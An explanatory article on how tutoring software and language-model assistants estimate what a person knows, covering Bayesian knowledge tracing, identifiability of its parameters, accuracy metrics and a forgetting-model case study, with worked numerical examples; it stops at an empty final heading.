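# How accurately AI systems can infer what a person knows or understands

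## What is being inferred, and how accuracy is measured

Knowledge inference means estimating what a person knows or understands from what they do, say or write. Teachers do this routinely. Software has done it since the 1990s, when tutoring programs began to estimate, answer by answer, which parts of a subject a pupil had learned, in order to choose what to set next. Conversational assistants built on large language models now make similar estimates about their users, sometimes from a single question. A person's knowledge state, meaning what they know at a given moment, can't be observed directly, so both teachers and software have to infer it from behaviour.

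Inferring understanding from behaviour can go wrong even when the behaviour looks excellent. *Benny's Conception of Rules and Answers in IPI Mathematics* (Erlwanger, 1973) describes a twelve-year-old, Benny, on a course in which pupils moved forward by scoring at least 80 percent on each test. Benny was among the few pupils who had completed the most units in the class, and his teacher considered him one of her best in mathematics. When Erlwanger asked him to multiply .7 by .5, he correctly answered .35. He treated the digits as whole numbers, counted the decimal places in the question, and put that many in the answer. He used the same method for addition, so he gave .07 as the sum of .3 and .4 instead of .7.

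A program given only Benny's multiplication would have marked his answer right and moved him along. An assistant faces much the same problem when a user's question contains a technical term. A doctoral student in computer science may write "quantum computing" without understanding much of the physics, and Cao and Huang (2026) point out in *Clarify User Expertise* that anyone can paste a jargon-heavy question from the web.

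Answers marked wrong can also give a false picture of what a student knows. The answer key for Benny's course listed only one form of each answer, so if he wrote 2/4 where the key had 1/2, the classroom aide marked him wrong, even though he knew the two were equal.

### Knowledge and performance

Psychologists distinguish learning from performance. *Learning Versus Performance* (Soderstrom and Bjork, 2015) defines learning as a relatively permanent change in knowledge or behaviour that carries over to new situations. Performance is what an observer can measure during practice or immediately afterwards, and it fluctuates for temporary reasons.

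Performance can understate or overstate learning. In a 1930 experiment, rats that got no food for finding their way through a maze made many errors for ten days. When food appeared on day 11, their errors fell at once to about the level of rats that had been fed all along, so they had been learning the maze while their performance hardly improved. People with the same perfect score can also have learned different amounts. In a 1929 study, two groups studied word lists until they could recall every word. One group stopped there, while the other studied for as long again and remembered more on tests up to 28 days later. Practice schedules can even have opposite effects on performance and learning. Repeating one thing over and over usually raises scores during the session, while spreading the practice out usually does more for later memory.

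So a run of right answers during practice is a record of performance, and it supports a conclusion about knowledge only with further assumptions.

The kind of knowledge being inferred also matters. Cao and Huang distinguish knowing facts, knowing when to apply them, and knowing intuitively how to do something. A person can recall a definition and be unable to use it, or use a procedure reliably and be unable to say why it works. Benny fits neither description neatly, since he could explain his procedures fluently. He turned fractions into decimals by adding the top number to the bottom one, and told Erlwanger that 4/11 and 11/4 both came to 1.5. This misunderstanding was not apparent from his marks, and it emerged only because someone asked him a question that was not on the tests.

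### From answers to an estimate

Most of the formal methods come from tutoring software. Knowledge tracing is the task of estimating a learner's changing knowledge state from the sequence of their right and wrong answers. Its classic version, Bayesian knowledge tracing (BKT), dates from the mid-1990s. BKT divides a subject into skills, such as adding fractions, and treats each skill as something a student either has or lacks. The estimate is one number, p, the probability that the student has the skill. Slater and Baker, in *Degree of Error in Bayesian Knowledge Tracing Estimates*, set out the four parameters that govern it:

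- K0, initial knowledge: the probability that a student has the skill before the first question on it.
- T, learning: the probability that a student who lacks the skill acquires it at a given practice opportunity.
- G, guess: the probability of a right answer without the skill.
- S, slip: the probability of a wrong answer with the skill.

Each skill has its own four values, and in the standard version every student shares them.

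A right answer can come about in two ways. Either the student has the skill and does not slip, which has probability p(1 − S), or the student lacks it and guesses, which has probability (1 − p)G. By Bayes' theorem, the new estimate is the first of these as a share of the total:

p after a right answer = p(1 − S) / [p(1 − S) + (1 − p)G]

The same reasoning covers a wrong answer, which comes either from a slip or from a student who lacks the skill and fails to guess:

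p after a wrong answer = pS / [pS + (1 − p)(1 − G)]

The student may also have learned something from the attempt. BKT therefore adds a learning step after either kind of answer:

new p = p + (1 − p)T

Suppose K0 is 0.36, T is 0.10, G is 0.30 and S is 0.05. The probability that a student has the skill and answers correctly is 0.36 × 0.95 = 0.342, and the probability that a student lacks it and guesses correctly is 0.64 × 0.30 = 0.192. After one right answer, the estimated probability that the student has the skill is 0.342 / 0.534, or 0.64, and the learning step raises it to 0.68. Two more right answers raise it to 0.88 and then 0.96, just past the usual cutoff of 0.95 for letting a student move on. If the first answer had been wrong, the estimate would have dropped to 0.04, and the learning step would have raised it only to 0.13. Wrong answers change the estimate more here because students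 with the skill rarely slip, while students without it guess right fairly often.

The model can also use its estimate to predict whether the next answer will be right. The probability is p(1 − S) + (1 − p)G, which is 0.74 when p = 0.68.

Standard BKT simplifies heavily by assuming that students don't forget and that each skill is independent of the others. Someone has to decide beforehand which questions test which skill, and the parameters have to be estimated from data that several different sets of values may fit equally well. BKT also assumes that a right answer without the skill is an accident that happens with the same probability each time, but Benny's rule gave the right answer to multiplication problems every time. Three right answers in a row would have carried him past the cutoff in the example above. If the designers had treated multiplication and addition of decimals as separate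 skills, his errors in addition would not have changed the estimate for multiplication.

BKT also requires answers that someone has marked. In conversation, answers are usually unmarked, and the evidence is "buried in free-form language", according to *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (2026). An assistant must first work out which parts of a message count as evidence.

A second family of models comes from test design. Item response theory, whose roots go back to the 1920s, gives each person an ability and each question a difficulty on the same scale. In its simplest form, the Rasch model, the chance of a right answer is 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty)), an S-shaped curve called a logistic function. A person whose ability equals the difficulty has a chance of 0.50, which rises to 0.73 with one more unit of ability and 0.88 with two. Fuller versions add terms for guessing, inattention and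 how sharply a question separates strong people from weak ones. *Learning meets Assessment* (Deonovic, Yudelson and colleagues, 2018) explains that the original theory treats ability as one fixed quantity, which suits ranking people on an examination. BKT follows change over time but treats each skill as either known or not known.

### Stand-ins for the truth

Researchers can't observe a person's knowledge directly, so they compare an estimate of it with something they can observe. Reported accuracy always measures how well the estimate matches that substitute. Five substitutes are in common use.

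- The next answer. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Knowledge Tracing*, call performance prediction the most popular way of judging a traced knowledge state. It is cheap and plentiful, but guesses and slips blur it. If half a class has a skill, and G and S are as in the example above, then someone who knew exactly which pupils had it would still predict only 82.5 percent of answers correctly. The next answer also reveals nothing about what the pupil will remember next month.
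- A separate test, meaning one outside the data that produced the estimate, such as an unaided exam afterwards. A test soon after practice still measures performance to a large extent, and a delayed one comes closer to learning. Either way it samples only some of the questions that could have come up. Benny passed plenty of tests.
- A self-rating. Watanabe and Ishimaru (2026), in *Can AI Guess What You Know?*, had language models infer what 27 people knew from their workplace's Slack messages, then asked those people to rate their own understanding. This leaves out whatever people fail to notice about themselves. Ratings also move: participants in *ExPerT* (2026) revised theirs within a session, upwards as a topic grew familiar and downwards when they met something unexpected.
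- An expert's label, for instance a teacher's judgement. The expert is also working backwards from behaviour, and may have seen little of it. Benny spoke to his teacher mainly to get a test, a new assignment or help, and she thought highly of his mathematics.
- A simulated user, whose knowledge the researchers set themselves. Slater and Baker generated 51,030 artificial datasets from chosen BKT parameters, because with real students nobody can know the true probability of a slip. Cao and Huang used language models to play users, and hid more or less of the relevant knowledge from each according to the level it was to play. The truth is then exact, but it concerns an artificial person, and a method that reads the simulation well may do worse with people who hesitate, bluff or half remember.

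### Measures of accuracy

The simplest measure is the percentage of predictions that are correct, but it means little without a base rate for comparison. *Stable and Faithful Explanations for Knowledge Tracing* (Padi, Morampudi and colleagues, 2026) used two sets of records from one tutoring platform, in which pupils answered 69.7 and 65.9 percent of questions correctly. A program that always predicted "right" would score 69.7 percent on the first set with no information about any pupil, and that score is the base-rate baseline. A stricter baseline uses the success rate of each question, so a model cannot beat it just by identifying easy questions. *Empirical Evaluation of Deep Learning Models for Knowledge Tracing* (Sarsa, Leinonen and Hellas, 2021) compared neural networks with simple baselines, such as predicting the overall average or repeating the pupil's last result, and found that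 the baselines were sometimes more accurate.

Many studies instead report AUC ("area under the curve"), the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen right answer a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Suppose a model gave 0.8 and 0.6 to two answers that proved right, and 0.7 and 0.3 to two that proved wrong. It orders three of the four possible right-wrong pairs correctly, so its AUC is 0.75. Random guessing has an expected AUC of 0.5, and predicting the same number for everybody also gives 0.5, so AUC is harder to inflate with an overall base rate. But AUC depends only on the order of the predictions. Pelánek notes in *Metrics for Evaluation of Student Models* (2015) that halving every prediction leaves AUC unchanged, although a tutor that acted on the halved numbers would keep pupils practising far too long.

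When the truth is a rating on a scale, researchers usually measure accuracy by the mean absolute error, which is the average distance between the estimate and the rating. Watanabe and Ishimaru tried seven models, selected in October 2025. The best, Gemini 2.5 Flash, missed people's self-ratings by an average of about 21 points out of 100. Whether that is good depends on how much the ratings vary. If three people rate themselves 40, 70 and 90, a program that always answers 60 has a mean error of only 20 points, even though it doesn't distinguish between them.

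Rank correlation, by contrast, compares only the order of two lists, not how far apart their values are. It runs from 1 for the same order, through 0 for no relation, to −1 for the reverse order. Estimates of 10, 20 and 30 for those same three people would have a rank correlation of 1 and a mean error of 47 points. Those estimates would be good enough for choosing whom to ask for help, but useless for deciding how much to explain to each person.

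Mean absolute error is a poor choice when the outcome is either right or wrong, because it can give a less accurate model the better score. In Pelánek's example, a student answers correctly 70 percent of the time. A model that always predicts 0.7 has an expected absolute error of 0.42, while a model that always predicts 0.9 has an expected error of only 0.34. The Brier score, which averages the squared errors, is lower for the model that predicts 0.7, at 0.21 compared with 0.25.

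A language model may give different answers to the same request, so researchers also measure agreement between runs, often with a kappa statistic. Kappa is the observed agreement minus the agreement expected by chance, divided by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. If two runs agree on 80 percent of cases and chance would produce 50 percent, kappa is 0.3 / 0.5, or 0.6. Fleiss' kappa extends this to more than two runs. Runs can agree closely even when the model infers little. Cao and Huang asked GPT-4o five times to judge a user's expertise from a single question. On one dataset, a prompt that made the model reason step by step reached a kappa of 0.70, but the model answered "unknown" 89.6 percent of the time.

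The last measure is calibration, which is how closely predicted probabilities match actual success rates. If a model is well calibrated, about 80 percent of the answers it gives a 0.8 probability of being right are right. This too is easy to achieve without making useful predictions, since a model that always predicts the base rate is perfectly calibrated. Pelánek therefore pairs calibration with resolution, which measures how far the success rates for a model's different predictions differ from the base rate. If 70 percent of answers are right, always predicting 0.7 gives a Brier score of 0.21. A model that divides the answers into two equal groups with success rates of 0.9 and 0.5, and predicts those rates, is just as well calibrated and scores 0.17.

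Calibration also depends on what the probability refers to. Meng, Zhang and Lin (2026), in *One Mastery Threshold Does Not Fit All Knowledge Tracing Models*, applied the same cutoff of 0.80 to BKT and to deep knowledge tracing (DKT), a neural network that predicts the next answer. On one set of American school data, the cutoff let pupils move on in 88.9 percent of cases with BKT and 11.3 percent with DKT, although DKT was the much better predictor, with an AUC of 0.750 against 0.567. The two rates differ partly because BKT's number is the probability that a pupil has the skill, while DKT's is based on the probability of a correct answer. If questions are so fiddly that pupils with the skill slip on a quarter of them, even a pupil who certainly has it has only a 0.75 chance of answering correctly, and would never reach a cutoff of 0.80 on that probability. Recalibrating DKT can bring its predictions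 closer to the observed share of correct answers, but as Meng and colleagues note, that does not turn them into probabilities that a pupil has mastered the skill.

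## What answer records can and cannot determine

BKT's estimate is meant to be the probability that a pupil has a skill, but it depends on four parameters, K0, T, G and S, which software has to estimate from old answers. The estimate for every later pupil depends on the values it chooses. Statisticians call a model identifiable if unlimited data of a given kind would determine its parameters uniquely. If a model isn't identifiable, several sets of values can fit the records equally well, and more records of the same kind won't show which set to use.

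### Three parameter sets with one curve

In *Identifiability*, Beck and Chang (2007) argued that BKT has this problem and illustrated it with three sets of parameters. All three have a learning rate T of 0.10 and a slip rate S of 0.05, but they differ in how many pupils know the skill at the start and how often pupils who don't know it guess right.

| | No guessing | Some guessing | Heavy guessing |
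|---|---|---|---|
| K0 (knows the skill at the start) | 0.56 | 0.36 | 0.01 |
| G (guesses right without it) | 0.00 | 0.30 | 0.53 |
| Chance that the first answer is right | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Chance that the tenth answer is right | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Estimate of knowledge after one right answer | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.12 |

A graph of the class's average success looks the same in each case, but the estimates for an individual pupil differ widely. A right answer proves that the pupil has the skill if there is no guessing, but is very weak evidence if there is heavy guessing. In the heavy-guessing case, the chance of having the skill and answering correctly is 0.01 × 0.95, or 0.0095, while the chance of lacking it and guessing right is 0.99 × 0.53, or about 0.525. A right answer therefore raises the estimate only from 0.01 to 0.018, and nearly all of the final 0.12 comes from the learning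 step.

This affects what a tutor does next. A pupil who gets everything right passes the usual cutoff of 0.95 after one answer with the no-guessing values, after three with some guessing and after eight with heavy guessing. The estimates differ much less after wrong answers. After one wrong answer, they are 0.15, 0.13 and 0.10, respectively.

Beck and Chang then turned to real records from Project LISTEN's Reading Tutor, a program that uses speech recognition to mark children as they read aloud. In the 2002–2003 school year, 360 children, mostly aged six to eight, read about 1.95 million words with it. Beck and Chang treated each of 3,532 words as a separate skill. Under an ordinary fit, the average child would need 5,306 practices to master the word "Rome" and 22,313 to master "twist". About a quarter of the words had an estimated learning rate of 0.002 or lower, which would mean that children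 hardly learn them at all.

To fix this, they gave each parameter a prior distribution, which is a description of which values are plausible before the data come in. The kind they used works like adding imaginary pupils to the real ones. For K0 they added nine who knew the word and six who didn't, which centres the value on 9/15, or 0.6. Adding ninety and sixty would have centred it on the same value, but it would then have taken more real data to move it.

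With the priors in place, "Rome" took 16 practices and "twist" took 15. Predictions for children outside the training data improved only slightly, from an AUC of 0.614 to 0.620. Word frequency in English provided a more persuasive check, since children should start out knowing more of the common words. It accounted for 16 percent of the variation in K0 with the priors and 1 percent without them, although every word had the same priors.

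Beck and Chang expected critics to say that their numbers had no objective basis. They replied that leaving out a prior amounts to assuming that every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely, which is a worse assumption. That seems right. But when two sets of values predict the same data, no amount of data can correct a bad prior about which set is true. The estimate of what a child knows is then partly the researchers' opinion. *Discussion on identifiability and Bayesian inference* (2022), a post on a statistics blog, similarly describes non-identifiability as data so weak that the prior dominates.

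Van de Sande (2013), in *Properties of the Bayesian Knowledge Tracing Model*, worked out why the three curves coincide. After j practices, the share of pupils who still lack the skill is (1 − K0)(1 − T)^j. Putting that into BKT's formula for a right answer gives the average success rate:

average success = 1 − S − A(1 − T)^j, where A = (1 − S − G)(1 − K0)

Initial knowledge (K0) and the guess rate (G) affect the curve only through A, so the curve depends on three quantities although the model has four parameters. Raising the guess rate while lowering initial knowledge can leave the curve exactly the same. In Beck and Chang's example, A is about 0.42 with no guessing (0.95 × 0.44), some guessing (0.65 × 0.64) or heavy guessing (0.42 × 0.99).

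### What individual sequences add

An average discards the information about which pupil gave which answers. In *The Misidentified Identifiability Problem of Bayesian Knowledge Tracing*, Doroudi and Brunskill (2017) showed that with this information BKT is identifiable under mild conditions on its parameters, and that the problem Beck and Chang had found was not one of identifiability. They used an existing theorem about hidden Markov models, the family that includes BKT, in which an unseen state changes over time and produces visible signals. Van de Sande reached the same conclusion, for records that contain both right and wrong answers, by examining how the estimate changes after each answer.

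For example, Beck and Chang's three sets all give a pupil a 0.53 probability of getting the first question right, but they give different probabilities of getting the first two right. With no guessing, a pupil who gets the first question right has the skill, and gets the second right with probability 0.95. That probability is 0.74 with some guessing. It is 0.58 with heavy guessing, because most of the pupils who got the first question right guessed the answer and have to guess correctly again. The probability of getting both right, calculated from unrounded values, is 0.505, 0.395 and 0.309 respectively.

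So the class averages agree, but the pupils' individual records differ. Correct answers cluster in the same pupils when no one guesses and are scattered across the class when guessing is heavy. Records from a few hundred pupils would be enough to tell the three sets apart without a prior. Van de Sande therefore recommends fitting BKT by maximum likelihood, which uses each pupil's whole sequence, rather than by matching the averaged curve.

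Identifiability assumes unlimited data, but real data are limited. Suppose we compare the some-guessing values with a set in which G and K0 are both 0.33. The averaged curve is again the same, and the chance of two right answers falls only from 0.395 to 0.384. With only the first two answers as evidence, separating those figures by two standard errors would take roughly 7,500 pupils, although longer sequences would reduce that number. Confusing the two sets does little harm here, since the estimate after one right answer is 0.63 instead of 0.68, but such confusion does more harm in other models. The 2022 post on identifiability warns that near-nonidentifiability can be as bad as full nonidentifiability, and a parameter with little influence on the answers can take almost any value without making the fit much worse.

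Other exceptions would remain even with unlimited data. If pupils with a skill and pupils without it were equally likely to answer correctly, their answers would carry no information about who had it.

The correction leaves the 5,306 practices for "Rome" unexplained. Beck and Chang fitted their Reading Tutor models with expectation-maximisation, which works on individual sequences, so the ambiguity of the averaged curve can't have been the cause. Sparse data may have contributed, and expectation-maximisation can settle on a solution that is better than those near it but not the best overall. The remaining possibility is that BKT was a poor description of how those children learned to read words, so even its best fit was bad.

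### When the best fit contradicts the labels

Doroudi and Brunskill argue that researchers had been confusing identifiability with a separate problem that does occur in practice, which they call semantic model degeneracy. In this problem, the parameters that best fit the data are inconsistent with the ideas behind the model. Even if the data determine the parameters uniquely, the fitted values can't be interpreted as the quantities the parameters are named for.

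The clearest case is a fit in which G and S add up to more than 1. Pupils without the skill are then more likely to answer correctly than pupils with it, so a right answer counts as evidence that a pupil lacks the skill. With G at 0.6 and S at 0.5, a right answer lowers an estimate from 0.50 to 0.45 before the learning step. Ordinary data can produce such a fit. Van de Sande points out that if a class does well on the early questions and badly on the later ones, the best fit to its average is a falling curve, which requires G + S to exceed 1. A worksheet whose questions get steadily harder would have that effect even if every pupil were learning.

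One response is to forbid such values. Van de Sande derived two limits that keep the estimate behaving sensibly, G + S < 1 and T < 1 − S/(1 − G). Shchepakin, Sankaranarayanan and Zimmaro, in *Parametric Constraints for Bayesian Knowledge Tracing from First Principles*, required that a right answer never lower the estimate and a wrong one never raise it, even after the learning step. This led them to a lower limit on initial knowledge:

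K0 > (1 − G)T / (1 − S − G)

Only one of Beck and Chang's three sets passes all of Shchepakin and colleagues' tests. The no-guessing set fails because G must be above zero. The heavy-guessing set has a K0 of 0.01, far below the required minimum of 0.11, and a wrong answer raises its estimate from 0.01 to 0.10. That rise isn't obviously absurd, since a pupil who almost certainly lacked the skill may well be more likely to have it after attempting a question and seeing the correction. The limit on K0 rules out some odd fits, but also some reasonable descriptions of beginners.

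Even with these constraints, BKT's guess rate can reflect partial knowledge instead of guessing. Suppose 30 percent of a class fully understand a topic and slip on 5 percent of questions. The rest half understand it and answer 45 percent of questions correctly without guessing, and at each practice one in ten of them reaches full understanding. BKT fits this class perfectly, with K0 at 0.30, T at 0.10, G at 0.45 and S at 0.05. Those values satisfy every limit above, and enough data would identify them uniquely. But a pupil whose estimate is near zero knows nearly half of what the questions ask. A tutor that started such a pupil again from the beginning would waste the pupil's time, and the model's predictions would not reveal the error.

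The term "guess rate" is also misleading in the Reading Tutor. Beck and Chang centred their prior for it on 0.68 because the speech recogniser tended to score misread words as correct, so the rate reflects the microphone and its software at least as much as the child.

Doroudi and Brunskill showed that such failures can occur without unlucky data. They generated artificial answers from models of learning other than BKT, fitted BKT to them, and found that the fitted parameters could be degenerate. *Fairer but Not Fair Enough* (Doroudi and Brunskill, 2019) reports that wrong assumptions about learning can make a tutoring algorithm treat groups of students inequitably. Both BKT and the simpler rule of advancing anyone who gets several answers right in a row were susceptible to this.

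### Tests that leave people indistinguishable

BKT tracks one skill at a time, while cognitive diagnosis models estimate a person's whole profile of skills, often from a single test. The choice of questions can make that profile impossible to determine. These models start from a table, usually drawn up by experts, that lists the skills each question requires. In a common version, a person needs all the listed skills to answer a question correctly, apart from guesses and slips.

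Suppose some questions on a fractions test need only skill A, such as finding a common denominator, and the rest need both A and skill B, such as borrowing from a whole number. A person who has only B will get every question wrong, and so will a person who has neither skill. Their answers will be the same however many of these questions the test includes, so a model's estimate of whether such a person has B depends entirely on its assumptions about the population. If the model is built on the assumption that 70 percent of people who lack A have B, its estimate of the chance that a person with every answer wrong has mastered borrowing will also be 70 percent. Adding a question that needs only B would distinguish the two profiles.

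*Towards the Identifiability and Explainability for Personalized Learner Modeling* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) examines a related failure, in which a model gives different diagnoses to people whose answers are identical. Many such models start each learner's profile at random values and adjust it until it predicts the learner's answers, but many different profiles may predict those answers equally well. On one set of school mathematics exams, a neural model of this type gave the two learners different profiles in more than half of the pairs with identical answers.

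Li and colleagues measured the problem by giving each learner a "shadow" with exactly the same answers and comparing the two diagnosed profiles. Their identifiability score is the average of 1/(1 + d)², where d is the total difference between the two profiles. Identical profiles score 1, and a total difference of 0.5 scores 0.44. None of the existing models they tested reached 1. A multidimensional version of item response theory scored below 0.09 on all four datasets, although profiles with many dimensions have more room to differ, which lowers the score. Their own model always scores 1 because it computes the profile directly from the answers by a fixed formula, so identical answers produce identical profiles.

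That is fairer, since two pupils with the same record should get the same report. But a program that gave everybody the same profile would also score 1. The score measures only whether diagnoses are consistent. In the fractions example, a perfectly consistent model could still report, without evidence, that people know how to borrow.

### A forgetting rate that recorded difficulty

*Identifiability of a dissipative knowledge-dynamics model* (Kostanian and Beklaryan, 2026) provides the most thorough test of whether a fitted parameter measures what it is named for. The paper presents a model of learning and forgetting and proves when its parameters are identifiable. The model at first appeared to perform strikingly well on real data, but the paper's further analysis undermined that result.

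Their model gives a learner a level of mastery k, between 0 and 1, on each topic. Practice pushes k up and forgetting pulls it down:

rate of change of k = a(1 − k) − Λk

Here Λ is the topic's forgetting rate, and a is the effect of practice. This effect is proportional to 1 − e^(−αp), where p is the intensity of practice and α sets how quickly the effect levels off, so each extra repetition adds less than the last. Practice on one topic can also raise mastery of another, through a table of transfer weights meant to capture which topics help students learn which others. The chance of a right answer rises with k along an S-shaped curve, with a steepness and a difficulty for each topic.

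If practice stays constant, mastery k settles at a/(a + Λ), where learning and forgetting balance. A learning rate a of 0.3 per day and a forgetting rate Λ of 0.1 per day give a steady level of 0.75, as do rates of 0.6 and 0.2. The two cases therefore look the same once mastery has settled under steady practice. If practice then stops for ten days, mastery falls to 0.28 with the slower forgetting rate and 0.10 with the faster one.

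Kostanian and Beklaryan's theorem turns this reasoning into a practice schedule. For two topics, the schedule needs the following:

- A period of rest, with no practice on either topic. Only forgetting is then at work, and the fall in mastery gives Λ for each topic directly.
- A period of practice on the first topic alone, at more than one intensity. A single intensity can't separate a topic that responds weakly to hard practice from one that responds strongly to gentle practice. Doubling the intensity can. If the push nearly doubles, the response is far from levelling off, and if it barely changes, the response has almost levelled off. Watching the other topic during this period shows how much practice transfers to it.
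- The same for the second topic alone.

Given such a schedule, explicit formulas recover all eight of the model's parameters, and in principle seven well-placed observations are enough. The proof assumes that an observer can measure mastery directly, continuously and without noise. The result is a conjecture for more than two topics.

The formulas recovered the parameters of a two-topic model to within computer rounding error when simulated learners followed the schedule. In a five-topic simulation, ordinary training on the data recovered exactly which topics helped which. But the formulas are sensitive to noise. When Kostanian and Beklaryan added noise of 0.005 to the mastery values, the relative error was about 11 percent. It rose to 75 percent at 0.02, and at 0.05 the errors were about 34 times the true values.

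Kostanian and Beklaryan then fitted the model to records of 25,000 students from Junyi, an online learning platform, covering 39 topics. The fitted forgetting rates had a rank correlation of 0.83 with the difficulty of the topics, and this hardly changed when they repeated the training from different random starts. But a topic's difficulty was its error rate in the same logs, so the correlation was not independent evidence that people forget hard topics faster. They ran four controls to test whether it had anything to do with forgetting.

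The researchers first shuffled the order of each student's answers. Forgetting happens over time, so a rate that measures it should be meaningless in shuffled data. In the run they compared, the correlation fell from 0.845 to 0.829.

The next control was standard BKT, fitted to the same data. Its slip rates correlated with difficulty at 0.795. Standard BKT assumes that nobody forgets, so a correlation of this size can't be evidence that a model has detected forgetting.

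The other two controls concerned time. In the original run, time meant the number of questions answered, so a month's break counted the same as a minute's. Kostanian and Beklaryan put in the real times and compared the fitted rates with a direct measure of forgetting, which was how steeply accuracy on each topic fell as the gaps between practices lengthened. The correlation was a moderate 0.49. When they took the real times out again, it was 0.504, so the timestamps had contributed nothing to the correlation.

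In the balance formula, Λ affects the level at which mastery settles, and so the predicted success rate on the topic. Fitting therefore adjusts Λ so that the predicted rate matches how often people get the topic right, whether or not the data contain any information about forgetting. In a companion analysis, Kostanian and Beklaryan show that under steady practice the forgetting rate and the difficulty parameter can substitute for each other, and that the fitting procedure's starting values and settings determine how the effect is divided between them. When they replaced the 39 separate forgetting rates with a single rate for all topics, the model predicted answers exactly as well as before.

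Junyi's logs show real forgetting, with accuracy falling from 0.751 after gaps of less than an hour to 0.589 after gaps of more than thirty days. But only 2.4 percent of the answers came a day or more after the previous one. Nearly all the rest came within a single session, and they dominated the fit.

In a further experiment, Kostanian and Beklaryan separated the effect of the schedule from anything about the students. They kept the real timetable of all 25,000 students but replaced the answers with simulated ones, generated from known forgetting rates. In one version, every topic had the same true rate, 0.05, so the fitted rates should have been equal. Instead, they ranged from 0.030 to 0.085, almost exactly as with the real data, and correlated with difficulty at 0.72. In another version, the true rates varied but had no relation to difficulty. The fitted rates still correlated with difficulty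 at 0.69, and with the true rates at only 0.18. So most of the original correlation of 0.83 came from the timetable and the structure of the model. The gap between about 0.7 and 0.83 remains unexplained, and a real relation between difficulty and forgetting could contribute to it.

These results would prove little if the controls rejected everything, so Kostanian and Beklaryan also tested the controls on simulated data in which recovery should be possible. They gave 5,000 simulated learners a schedule like the one in the theorem, with rests and isolated practice at two intensities. With the settings they had originally planned, the fitted rates were almost unrelated to the true ones, whether or not the answers were in order, because forgetting barely affected the answers. A model given the true rates had an AUC only 0.0005 higher than a model given the same rates assigned to the wrong topics.

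They then chose settings under which forgetting made a visible difference. After controlling for difficulty, the fitted rates now correlated with the true rates at 0.40, and shuffling the answers reduced this to 0.03. The shuffle control can therefore detect real recovery. But the recovery was still poor. The true rates ranged from 0.01 to 0.2, while the fitted rates ranged only from 0.044 to 0.073 and correlated with difficulty at 0.98.

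### Passive records and designed observation

Kostanian and Beklaryan conclude that a larger log does not make up for badly arranged practice. Ordinary logs record whatever practice people happened to do, which is mostly bunched into sessions at a fairly constant pace. They advise scheduling real rests, varying the intensity of practice by a factor of two or more, and not testing people only when they know almost nothing or almost everything. They also recommend that anyone who claims to have measured a psychological quantity this way at least shuffle the data and try a simple baseline. Both checks are easy to run, and their own first reading of the data failed both. *Designing Learning Intervention Studies* applies similar reasoning to models that follow several skills over time, using conditions for identifiability to guide study design before anyone collects data.

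If a tutoring system stops setting questions on a skill once a pupil passes a cutoff, its records can't show whether the pupil still has that skill a month later. Similarly, if a platform's questions always combine two skills, its records can't show how well a pupil knows each one separately. Adding more pupils won't fill either gap, because both result from how the system chooses its questions.

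The claim of a "sharp boundary" between data that can reveal the mechanism and data that can't is harder to accept. BKT's parameters are identifiable from ordinary sequences, with no special schedule, so passive records don't always fail. Even for forgetting, Kostanian and Beklaryan measured a clear drop in accuracy from the same passive logs by looking directly at the long gaps. That estimate has a weakness, because students choose when to return and to which topics, and those who return to a topic after a month may be the ones who found it hard. Still, it is more informative than the 39 fitted rates. A good schedule is also not sufficient, since the positive control worked only with questions that separated high mastery from low much more steeply than Junyi's real questions do. The noise tests also suggest this, because a handful of right and wrong answers is a far noisier measure of mastery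 than the one that already made the formulas fail.

The real-data evidence is also narrow, coming from one model, one platform and one split of the students into training and test groups. Kostanian and Beklaryan acknowledge that the theorem doesn't strictly imply the failure. The method of checking is the main part that carries over to other models.

Designed observation can consist of a single question rather than a month-long timetable. More multiplication problems, however many, would not have distinguished Benny from a pupil who understood decimals, but one addition problem would. Someone has to consider Benny's rule a possibility before they can choose that question. A model that contains only "has the skill" and "lacks the skill" gives no reason to ask that question, and would record the wrong answer as a slip or as a gap in some other skill.

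## Predicting the next answer

Most published evidence about learner models comes from one kind of test. A tutoring platform's log lists the questions each pupil answered and whether each answer was right. Researchers give a model the first part of a pupil's record and have it predict whether the next answer is right. *A Survey of Explainable Knowledge Tracing* (Bai, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) defines the task as estimating P(r = 1 | X, e), where X is the record so far, e is the next question and r is 1 if the answer is right. The model then receives the real answer and moves on to the next question. After many thousands of predictions, the researchers calculate the model's accuracy or AUC.

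The test is reliable only if the answers to be predicted are properly hidden from the model. If some of a pupil's answers are in the training data and others are in the test, a model can score well by having learned that pupil's record. To prevent this, Zhang, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *A Case Study Reexamining the Cold-Start Problem in Knowledge Tracing Models*, divided their pupils into five groups, trained on four and tested on the fifth, then repeated the process with each group as the test group. Other details in the log can also reveal whether an answer was marked correct. On ASSISTments, an American mathematics platform that supplied many of the field's standard datasets, a pupil who asks to see the solution gets no credit for the question. Because the request reveals the mark, Worden, Heffernan and colleagues (2026), in *FoundationalASSIST*, withheld it for the question to be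 predicted.

### Recurrent networks and attention

BKT follows each skill separately. Deep knowledge tracing (DKT), which appeared in 2015, reads a pupil's whole record with a single recurrent network, meaning one that carries information forward from each step to the next. For a course with 50 skills, it works like this:

1. Each answer enters as a list of 100 numbers, one for every combination of skill and result. All are 0 except one, for instance the one for "fractions, right".
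2. The network keeps a running summary of the pupil, which had 200 numbers in the original version. It computes a new summary from the old one and the latest answer, using weights that it learned in training. Its units can hold a value over many steps until something in the input changes it.
3. Another set of weights turns the summary into 50 probabilities, one for a right answer on each skill.
4. In training, the program compares the next real answer with the probability for the skill it tested, then adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce the error.

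In *How Deep is Knowledge Tracing?*, Khajah, Lindsey and Mozer (2016) estimate that DKT has roughly 250,000 adjustable weights for 50 skills, while BKT needs 200 parameters for the same skills. Each BKT parameter has a name, but nobody can say what any one number in DKT's summary stands for.

Attention-based models, such as SAKT from 2019, weight each earlier answer by its relevance to the next question, instead of relying on a running summary. The model compares the next question with each earlier one and gives each pair a similarity score. It then raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, which produces weights that add up to 1. Scores of 2, 1 and 0, for example, become weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the pupil got only the second of those questions wrong, the weighted average of the marks (1 for right, 0 for wrong) is about 0.76. A real model averages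 long lists of learned numbers instead of marks, and passes the result through further layers to produce a probability. A later model, AKT, also gives less weight to answers from long ago.

### How the early results held up

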